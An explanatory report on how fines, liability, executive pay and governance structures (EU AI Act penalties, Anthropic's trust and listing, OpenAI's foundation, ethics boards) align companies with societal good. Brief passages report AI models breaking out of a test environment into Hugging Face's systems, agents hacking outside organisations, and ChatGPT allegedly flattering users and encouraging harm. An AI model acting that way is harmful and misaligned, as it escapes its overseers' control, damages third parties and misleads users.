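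A company could also find out whether financial arguments crowd out moral ones among its own managers. It could randomly assign managers to read a purely financial case for a bias test, a case based on fairness, or no argument, and then ask them all whether they would keep the test if the client stopped requiring it. If those who read the financial case were more willing to drop the test than those who read no argument, the financial case would have weakened their concern for applicants.

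## Making societal harm cost the company: fines, liability and executive pay

Fines, lawsuits and bonuses can align profit more closely with societal impact by making a company or its executives pay for harm that other people would otherwise bear. But the motive is still profit. A lender that tests its credit model just to avoid a fine will test only as much as the fine makes worthwhile.

### How large a fine has to be

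The economist Gary Becker (1968) set out the basic reasoning in *Crime and Punishment*. Someone who thinks only of money will break a rule if the expected gain is greater than the expected penalty. If *G* is a company's gain from breaking the rule, *F* is the fine, and *p* is the probability of having to pay it, the fine deters the company when:

$$pF>G$$

Suppose a company would gain $50 million by skipping a safety test and has a 10% chance of being punished. The fine must be more than $500 million to make skipping the test unprofitable on average. This is the break-even calculation for an avoided fine, solved for the fine instead of the probability. If the chance of punishment is only 1%, the fine must be more than $5 billion. Delay also raises the minimum fine. At a 10% chance of punishment, it rises from $500 million to about $805 million if the company would pay five years later and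 discounts future costs at 10% a year.

At some point the fine exceeds what the company can pay. If the company is worth $300 million, a $500 million fine costs its shareholders no more than a $300 million one, because either takes everything. At a 10% chance of punishment, they expect to lose at most $30 million, so no fine can outweigh the $50 million gain. The regulator would have to raise the chance of punishment above one in six, perhaps by hiring more inspectors or protecting whistleblowers.

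A regulator must also choose whether to base the fine on the company's gain or on the harm. If skipping the test did only $20 million of harm, a 10% chance of a $200 million fine would make the company pay for that harm on average. The company would still skip the test and keep the difference. Many economists would accept this because the gain is larger than the harm. But it is the wrong result for a side constraint such as the ban on knowing discrimination, where the expected fine has to exceed the gain.

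A fine that is much too small may be worse than none if executives start to treat it as the price of breaking the rule, as the day-care parents may have done.

### Fines under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, caps fines at a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the text as amended in July 2026. The table applies these caps to a company with a turnover of €10 billion and assumes a 10% chance of punishment.

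| Breach | Maximum fine | For this company | Gain the fine can offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using AI in a way the Act bans | €35m or 7% | €700m | €70m |
| Breaking most other duties | €15m or 3% | €300m | €30m |
| Giving authorities misleading information | €7.5m or 1% | €100m | €10m |

At these odds, a company can expect to profit from breaking one of the ordinary duties if the breach is worth more than 0.3% of its turnover. Regulators may consider the company's gain when they set the fine, but they cannot exceed the maximum, even if the gain was larger.

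The AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act for the European Commission, can also charge some companies up to 5% of their average daily turnover for each day a breach continues. This company would pay up to about €1.4 million a day. That gives it a good reason to stop once the AI Office has found the breach, but does little more to deter a breach that nobody is likely to find.

Small firms face the lower of the two maximum fines. A start-up with a turnover of €4 million would pay at most €120,000 for breaking an ordinary duty, so one mistake need not bankrupt it. But turnover is a poor measure of the harm a start-up's product can do. If the chance of punishment were 10%, even the maximum fine would offset a gain of only €12,000.

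Companies that provide general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, face a separate maximum fine of 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine them only if they broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

Many of the Act's duties do not apply yet. The bans on practices such as harmful manipulation have applied since February 2025, and the duties of general-purpose model providers since August 2025. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine those providers, and companies had to start labelling deepfakes and telling people when they were talking to a chatbot. A ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images took effect on 2 December.

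The rules for high-risk uses, which include hiring and access to essential services, were due in August 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's guide *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the EU postponed most of them to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to August 2028, partly because the technical standards companies needed were late. A firm that had planned to test its hiring model only to avoid these fines could now delay the work for 16 months, although a biased model would harm applicants just as much in the meantime. The firm would still face legal risk under discrimination and data protection laws.

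### The chance of getting caught

Even a large maximum fine deters little if regulators rarely discover breaches. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post. It also reports that by March, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission whom to contact about national enforcement.

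The European Commission now offers the public a way to complain and employees a secure way to report violations, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August*. Whistleblowers could matter more than inspectors, because staff often know about a skipped test long before outsiders do.

The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. It was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

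*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in late November the Commission was still asking both companies how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed. Campaigners and researchers had urged EU leaders to follow these questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. No fine under the Act appears to have followed by early December, so executives still have to guess how likely one is.

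### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

Lawsuits can punish a company without waiting for a specialised regulator. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate suits on 14 October. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), these eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to imitate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. They say ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged people to harm themselves or others.

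The states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people about safety testing and undermining safety for profit, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Some allegations concern non-users of ChatGPT, including companies that OpenAI's AI agents allegedly hacked.

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that no system can be perfect. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Fortune notes that all the allegations may concern events before then. The states doubt that the current version is safer. The watchdog Common Sense Media said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

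No court has decided whether the allegations are true. If the states win, OpenAI may have to pay penalties and damages and change how ChatGPT works. Some states also want to restrict OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that they are aligned with human values. OpenAI could not simply pay and carry on under such an order, as it could with a fine.

A settlement with Meta suggests how much companies could have to pay for societal harm. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures, which ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and settled claims by nearly every state. The payment is almost 9% of Meta's 2025 revenue and exceeds the AI Act's maximum fine on that revenue, which would be roughly $14 billion. The case against OpenAI is smaller so far, with eight states suing, compared with the 42 attorneys general who took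 part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

OpenAI says it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". After its settlement, Meta likewise urged competitors to adopt similar safety measures. Both companies have a commercial reason to want this, because they lose fewer customers over a safeguard when their rivals must have it too. Holding one company liable can therefore create pressure for an industry-wide law.

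These suits rely on consumer protection law. If a company's liability depends on what it told customers about safety, it can reduce the risk by promising less instead of making the product safer. The law is also a poor fit for a rejected tenant, who bought nothing from the company that produced the report and may never have read its claims.

### Holding executives personally liable

A company's fine may barely affect the person who made the decision. Suppose a chief executive who owns 0.1% of a company will receive a $2 million bonus for launching a product on time, and the launch carries a 10% chance of a $500 million fine. The expected fine is $50 million, but the executive's share is only $50,000, so the executive still expects to gain $1.95 million. At the same 10% chance, a personal fine would have to exceed $19.5 million to outweigh that gain. Many executives could not pay that much,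 which is one argument for adding bans from the industry or, for the worst conduct, prison.

In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026), Giorgos Tsetis draws on his experience running a supplement company to argue for personal liability. Tsetis, who now invests in AI companies including Anthropic and xAI, says corporate penalties are often "just another line item". He would punish leaders who release a system they know to be seriously dangerous, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems from regulators. He would not punish them for every failure, and he leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

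American food and drug law already allows this kind of liability. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain, over rats in a warehouse. Prosecutors had to prove only that Park had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. They did not have to prove intent. The $250 fine shows that personal liability can come with a trivial penalty, although the conviction itself was probably the greater punishment.

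Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016, is a more detailed model. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, regulators can fine or ban the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament originally wanted managers to prove they had taken such steps, but in 2016 it moved the burden of proof to the regulators.

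One banking case involved a decision like those AI executives face. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not made sure the bank got enough assurance that its IT supplier was ready. A similar rule for AI could require a company to name the executive who must check that a hiring model has passed its bias test before launch.

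In the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the firms were answering their own regulator and there was no comparison group. A better study would compare the change in misconduct at firms under the regime with the change at similar firms not yet covered, which would have been possible before Britain extended the regime to most other financial firms in 2019.

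### Paying executives for safety

A company can also tie executives' pay to safety. Suppose 5% of a $10 million bonus depends on a safety target that the executive can meet only by delaying a product. The delay would cut the other 95% of the bonus by a tenth. By delaying, the executive would gain $0.5 million for safety but lose $0.95 million from the rest of the bonus, ending up $0.45 million worse off.

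If *w* is the share of the bonus that depends on safety, delaying pays, in millions of dollars, only when:

$$10w>0.1\times 10(1-w)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad w>\tfrac{1}{11}\approx 9.1\%$$

The part of the bonus that depends on safety has to be larger if the executive might meet the target without the delay. If the chance of that is 50%, more than 16.7% of the bonus would have to depend on safety. An executive who holds $100 million of company stock also loses $1 million if the delay lowers the stock price by 1%.

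A board could instead pay no bonus unless the product passes its safety test. The executive in the example would then lose $1 million by delaying and $10 million by launching a product that fails. This gives the executive a much stronger incentive to pass the test, but also to make the test easier.

Companies already tie executive pay to environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals. *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (Cohen, Kadach and colleagues, 2023) found that the share of companies in its international sample that did so rose from 1% in 2011 to 38% in 2021. Companies that adopted these incentives also improved on some of the targeted outcomes. However, the incentives may not have caused the improvements, because a board that already plans to cut emissions may add a bonus for doing so.

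Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) are more sceptical in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*. They examined chief executives' pay at companies in the S&P 100, an index of large American firms. Slightly more than half of the companies used ESG goals in setting pay, but few disclosed how much pay depended on them. Among those that did, the share was mostly between 1.5% and 3% of total pay. In the example above, that would be far too little to make a delay worthwhile.

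Bebchuk and Tallarita also argue that larger incentives could do harm. Companies usually choose goals that cover a few interests of a few groups, and an executive paid to meet those goals may neglect other interests. For instance, a chief executive rewarded for reducing a chatbot's conversations about self-harm might put less effort into preventing emotional dependence, which is harder to measure. They add that outsiders often can't tell whether ESG goals change what executives do or just give them extra money.

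Badawi and Bartlett (2024) found some support for that suspicion in *ESG Overperformance?*, a study of large American companies. Only about 2% of the companies that reported their results missed all their ESG targets, while 22% missed all their financial targets. It is more likely that many of the ESG goals were easy than that executives were unusually good at meeting them.

Microsoft, which builds AI models and sells access to OpenAI's, offers a real example, although it concerns cybersecurity and not the wider effects of AI. After hackers broke into its systems, the company announced in 2024 that one third of the individual-performance part of senior leaders' bonuses would depend on their security work. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, also asked the board to reduce his cash bonus that year, and received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. But his total pay rose by 63% to $79.1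 million, mostly in shares. The reduction was a public admission of responsibility, but it was small compared with the reward for a rising share price.

Companies also usually pay bonuses before slow harms appear. To address this, British regulators required banks, from January 2015, to be able to reclaim bonuses for at least seven years after awarding them. A company that makes AI companions for children could do the same, but it would have to decide in advance what evidence of harm would be enough to take the money back.

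### Box-ticking and excessive caution

A company that acts only to avoid a penalty has reason to satisfy the rule as cheaply as it can. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias and to publish the results. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. The law covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers largely judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no published audit may therefore have broken the law or decided that it did not apply, and in both cases applicants see no audit results.

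Personal liability can also produce paperwork, because a manager who may have to show that they took reasonable steps will want a record of every step, whether or not it made anyone safer. British financial firms have complained about this, and in July 2025 the government set out to halve the burden that the senior managers regime places on them. But some of the paperwork is useful. A signed statement that a model passed its bias test, for example, makes it harder for an executive to claim later that nobody was responsible.

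Penalties can also make executives too cautious. Suppose an AI system that helps nurses decide which patients need urgent treatment would prevent 100 deaths a year but cause five others. The developer would make $30 million a year from it and expects to pay $10 million for each death it causes. Selling the system would lose the developer $20 million a year, so the developer keeps it off the market, and 95 more people die each year. If the system were sold, the families of the five could sue, but the 100 people it saved would never know it had saved them and would have no way to reward the company.

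Judging executives by their decisions rather than by the outcome reduces this problem. Under a rule like Britain's, an executive who tested the system carefully, told hospitals about its errors and worked to reduce them should face little risk of punishment for the five deaths. But such a rule doesn't settle who should compensate the families.

In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine led several American manufacturers to stop making it. In 1986 Congress created a programme, funded by a tax on each dose, that compensates people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. A similar fund could compensate patients harmed by medical AI while keeping useful systems on the market. Developers whose systems did more harm would have to pay more into the fund, to preserve their incentive to prevent errors.

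## Giving someone the duty and the power to put society first

Fines and bonuses work through profit, but a company can also make societal impact a reason for its decisions, independent of profit. Its founders can write a public purpose into the charter, or let people with no financial stake choose the directors. An ordinary company can require an impact assessment before a launch, or set up a committee that can stop one. How well these measures work depends on whether someone has both the duty and the power to put society first.

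### What a public benefit corporation must do

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance that benefit with the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Unlike directors of an ordinary company, they don't have to justify a safeguard by showing that it serves the company's long-run interests.

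Suppose the tenant-screening company took this form and named fair access to housing as its purpose. Its board could spend $2 million on the database check and say openly that it did so for the applicants. It could also consider the applicants' $6 million of losses, decide that the shareholders' $2 million mattered more, and reject the check. Under Delaware law, directors satisfy the duty to balance these interests if they are informed and disinterested, and if at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve their decision. This is a low bar, and it lets directors decide how much weight to give each interest. A cap on wrongful rejections, written into the charter, would be much stricter.

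People the company harms, such as a rejected tenant, also can't enforce the duty, because only shareholders can sue over a breach of it. At a listed company, they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At a company worth $1 trillion, $2 million is 0.0002% of the shares, so thousands of investors could sue. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to shareholders. Since 2020, Delaware has also let a simple majority of shareholder votes end the company's special status, unless its charter requires a larger majority.

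### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), gives the company's public benefit as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Two directors could fully accept that wording and still disagree about whether to release a particular model.

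Anthropic therefore added a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and can elect and remove most of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the founders wanted directors to have the right incentives when their decisions would reach far beyond the company. The prospectus divides the votes as follows:

| Who holds the shares | Class | What they can vote on |
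|---|---|---|
| The Trust | T (one share) | Four of the seven directors |
| The seven co-founders | F (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the other three directors |
| The public, and the founders as ordinary owners | A | The remaining 49.9% |
| Employees other than the founders | E | A few limited matters |
| Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | N | Only what the law requires |

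The founders' special share pays nothing. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still control the special share's vote. If most founders can't agree on how to vote it, its vote follows the public's. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. The staggered terms make it slower for shareholders to replace directors.

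The Trust chooses directors but does not run the company. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) includes remarks making this point by Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. A trustee who thought a new model was dangerous would have to persuade the directors to stop it, or replace them. The Trust's choices make up a majority of the board only when all four of its seats are filled. One was vacant in October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors from the Trust and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie.

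The trustees' expertise matters too. The four current trustees are a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, and a Harvard physicist. A fifth seat is empty. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thinks the group looks suited to good corporate governance rather than AI safety (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

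The rules for abolishing the Trust changed with the listing. The original design had a failsafe that let a large enough majority of shareholders overrule the Trust, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Now all seven co-founders and a majority of voting shareholders must agree to abolish it, NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports. This protects the Trust from impatient investors, and any one founder can block its abolition, but it gives the Trust much less protection if the founders agree with one another. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over delaying a model, founders and employees could "ally against the trustee". The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders can't check its detailed terms.

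Founders and employees now have a great deal to lose from a delay. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, and each has pledged to give away 80%, which would still leave at least $4 billion. The company's 5,300 employees hold about $232 billion of its equity. That averages nearly $44 million each, though the real holdings are surely very uneven. An employee with the average holding would lose about $440,000 from a 1% fall in the share price.

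Anthropic also needs investors. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, considers this need the real limit on whatever good intentions the founders and trustees have. Mowshowitz's figures partly support her view. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, which would easily cover a delay of some months, but it had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing.

### What Anthropic told investors

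In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company adds that a catastrophe might cost more than the whole insurance industry could cover. Anthropic also tells buyers of its public shares that they generally won't be able to affect any shareholder vote.

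Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic says little about the risks to anyone other than investors, and wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. The complaint is really about securities law, which protects people who buy shares. A prospectus covers a cyberattack on a hospital because the hospital might sue, but a public version would have to describe what happened to the patients.

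Investors also need to know how much profit the company would give up for safety. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the duty to balance interests could lead some investors to value the shares less. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to bear real costs, and notes that the prospectus does not commit it to slowing development unless the rest of the industry does too. If Anthropic intends to make large sacrifices, it has given its new shareholders only a vague warning.

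### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI started as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the foundation owns 26% of the company but can appoint and remove all of its directors. At Anthropic, the Trust chooses four of the seven directors.

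The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, set conditions before letting the change go ahead. Under California's agreement, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general required directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security.

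Delaware's condition is stricter than a duty to balance. A director of the screening company could reject the database check because of what it cost shareholders, but an OpenAI director may not reject a safety measure for that reason. The condition still doesn't guarantee a result, because a director who wants to release a model can sincerely argue that people will benefit from having it sooner, and OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The condition also makes a public official responsible for holding OpenAI to its promises, whereas nobody has that role for Anthropic on behalf of people who own no shares.

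Chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides on releases, so the committee has to step in to stop one. The foundation's directors may hesitate because most also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Delaware required at least two foundation directors to stay off the company's board. One is Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

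Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, told Gioino (2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*) that OpenAI's directors are not really any more constrained than they were in 2023. Fried also expects that if the structure puts off investors when OpenAI tries to list its shares, the company may ask the attorneys general to relax the terms.

### Guardians who make things worse

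Fried and Idan Reiter studied companies that let guardians of a mission overrule investors, and found only three: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board that could protect the brand's social mission and choose its own successors. In 2021 the board decided not to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner, and investors and several American states retaliated against Unilever. In 2022 Unilever overrode the board and gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, so the board's decision led to the outcome it had wanted to prevent.

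Gioino reports that Unilever lost more than $20 billion of market value in the months after the decision. The ice cream dispute can't explain all of that, because Unilever's shares also fell sharply in January 2022, when investors learned it had tried to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business.

Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about safety, so it is unclear how far the directors were defending the mission. Either way, they had an undisputed legal right to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the decision last against opposition from the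 staff and investors the company depended on.

Before the listing, Fried preferred Anthropic's arrangement because investors could abolish the Trust. Fried thought that trustees who knew this would push the company in their direction without going too far. That is sensible if the main danger is reckless trustees, but trustees who back down whenever investors object are of little use if the main danger is that the company will put profit ahead of society. Three companies are too few to show which danger is greater.

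### The delay of November 2026

On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary over safety and not to bend to business or political pressure. Eleven days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Amodei said that no incident had prompted these steps.

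The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks. One likely reason for the small effect is that Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the delay. The estimate does not cover the pause on releases, which could matter more to the public because people can't use an unreleased model to commit fraud.

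The delay also cost Anthropic less than it seems, because the company could go on selling its existing models, which had brought in $16.8 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic had commercial reasons to delay too, since a model that helped someone carry out a serious attack could badly damage the company, especially so soon after listing. On the other hand, Anthropic acted alone, which its prospectus had not committed it to do, and the delay gave its rivals six weeks. The announcement is consistent with both caring about safety and protecting a valuable reputation.

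### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a harder test, because the cost was larger and the company could have ended the dispute by giving in. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. It later insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain.

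A federal court in California largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation two to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" whatever the result, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

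The lost contract was small, at just over 1% of one quarter's revenue. The designation was more serious, because it gave other companies that work with the Pentagon a reason to avoid Claude. But Claude also rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps within days of the ban, and giving in might have driven away researchers who had joined Anthropic because of its principles.

What matters here is how likely a company that cared only about money would have been to do the same thing. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that Anthropic acts on principle or for profit. All the other numbers are invented too:

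| Decision | Chance that a principled company does it | Chance that a profit-seeking company does it | Probability of principle afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay training by six weeks | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| Refuse the Pentagon and keep refusing | 80% | 20% | 80% |

An observer who thinks the publicity was worth more than the lost business would put a much higher figure than 20% in the second row, and would learn less from the refusal. The refusal also covered only two uses, which Anthropic treated as side constraints. Anthropic was willing to sell its technology for other military work, and Tangermann reports that the Pentagon relied heavily on it in the war with Iran.

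### Comparable decisions at OpenAI and Google

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, for anyone to download. Altman said the company needed more time for safety tests because nobody can take weights back once they are public. OpenAI released the model less than four weeks later. The reasoning was sound, but OpenAI lost little revenue by waiting, since it was giving the model away.

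Google made a decision in 2018 that looks more like Anthropic's. It had a contract for Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, and some resigned. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. Google's sales staff had expected the work to grow to $250 million a year, according to emails published by The Intercept.

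In February 2025 Google deleted those two commitments. Its executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values. Five months later, Google and Anthropic each received a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Commerce seems to have prevailed at Google, but the evidence is no more conclusive than it is for Anthropic, since some people at Google may sincerely have changed their minds about national defence. The episode does show that Google's 2018 principles were not a lasting constraint, because the executives who were supposed to follow them could also delete them.

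### Writing ethical requirements into ordinary planning

Most companies have no trust or foundation to overrule their executives, but they can still change what executives consider when making decisions. Agbese and colleagues proposed an "ethical risk requirements stack", which treats ethical requirements as business risks and handles them through agile portfolio management, a way of setting priorities across all of a company's projects. At a bank, for example, executives might name unfair loan refusals as a risk for the whole company. Managers would turn that into a requirement for each credit model, and developers would write the tests. The chief advantage is that someone senior has to be responsible for the risk. But a business risk is a risk to the company, so executives could easily leave out unfair refusals that never harm the bank.

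The Finnish researchers then worked with 12 software executives on a project to develop autonomous ships. In eight workshops, they wrote 253 "user stories", short statements of what someone wants from a system and why. In one, a company's chief executive wants to know how the system handles data before sending trucks, to be sure nothing will leak. Nine of the executives helped rank 177 of the stories, from those the project must have to those it could leave out.

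The executives originally picked 11 topics, and seven made the final list of requirements: traceability, communication, data quality, access to data, privacy, security and accessibility. The final list left out explainability, auditability, environmental impact and system safety. This is surprising for a project that worked on crewless ships and aimed partly to cut emissions. The executives may have thought others were already handling safety. But the sample stories the researchers published are all told from the point of view of people inside a company or project, such as a data protection manager, and none from that of a passenger or someone in a small boat nearby. Requirements based on what users want will probably miss the concerns of people who never use the product.

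The researchers put the results into a one-page form, the "ethical requirements canvas". Its nine boxes cover matters such as stakeholders, resources, effects on society, the costs of meeting or ignoring a requirement, and possible income. The researchers present it as a tool for making a business case and acknowledge that it could encourage companies to do only what the law requires. They had not yet tested it with management teams. Executives who fill it in must at least write something about effects on outsiders, but the form has no guidance on what to do when they expect both serious harm to society and high income.

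### Impact assessments

In an impact assessment, a company answers similar questions before putting a system into use, and its answers sometimes have legal consequences. Under the GDPR, a company that plans high-risk processing of personal data must assess the risks to the people concerned. If it can't reduce a high risk, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts, and the authority can forbid the processing.

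The EU's AI Act will also require some organizations to assess how their AI systems could affect fundamental rights, a duty now postponed to December 2027. A bank that scores borrowers will have to describe who could suffer harm, how staff will oversee the system and what the bank will do if something goes wrong, and then notify a regulator. But the Act doesn't set a limit on how much harm is acceptable. The duty covers only public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer with a hiring model is exempt, although its applicants have just as much at stake.

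### Review bodies that can and cannot stop a product

A committee can ask harder questions than a form, but 53% of executives in IBM's survey called their AI ethics bodies ineffective. The history of two such bodies suggests why.

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major releases. In late 2022, Microsoft began testing a version of its Bing search engine in India that used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Microsoft later confirmed to The New York Times that the board had not approved the test beforehand. The board's authority to refuse a release did not help when a product team did not ask for approval.

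Axon, which makes Tasers, had an outside ethics board that could only advise. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a trial of Taser-armed drones for police. After a mass shooting at a school in Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans for such drones in schools anyway. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned in protest, and the company paused the project. The resignations had more effect than the vote, but board members can resign only once.

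A company that wanted its committee to work could set its software to block a launch until the committee signs off. It could also let the committee publish its reasons when executives overrule it, and prevent those executives from dismissing its members. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the authority to halt a release, and its chair doesn't sit on the company's board. It is harder to know how the committee behaves, because OpenAI doesn't have to publish the committee's deliberations. A committee that never stops a release may have made the company more careful, or may simply approve whatever it sees.

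### Shareholders and staff

Shareholders can put AI ethics to a vote. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, a trade union federation, asked Apple and Netflix to report on how they use AI and what ethical guidelines they follow. Both proposals failed, but they won about 37% of the vote at Apple and 43% at Netflix, which is high for proposals that management opposed. However, they asked only for a report, which costs a company much less than giving up a product.

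Founders who control a company can outvote all its other shareholders. If the founders' special share in Anthropic went against a safety proposal, the proposal would get at most 49.9% of the vote, even if every other shareholder supported it. The founders could also block shareholders who wanted the company to drop a safeguard. Whether this control is good for society depends on the founders' judgement, which other shareholders cannot overrule.

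Employees may have more influence, because AI companies compete fiercely for them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 over safety. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on the day of the listing, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters who wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. Some former allies in AI safety now see the company as a threat. Anthropic replied that it remains true to its vision and is trying to get companies to compete on safety. The protest probably did not cause Amodei's delay 11 days later, because Amodei had been writing about pacing AI development since September.

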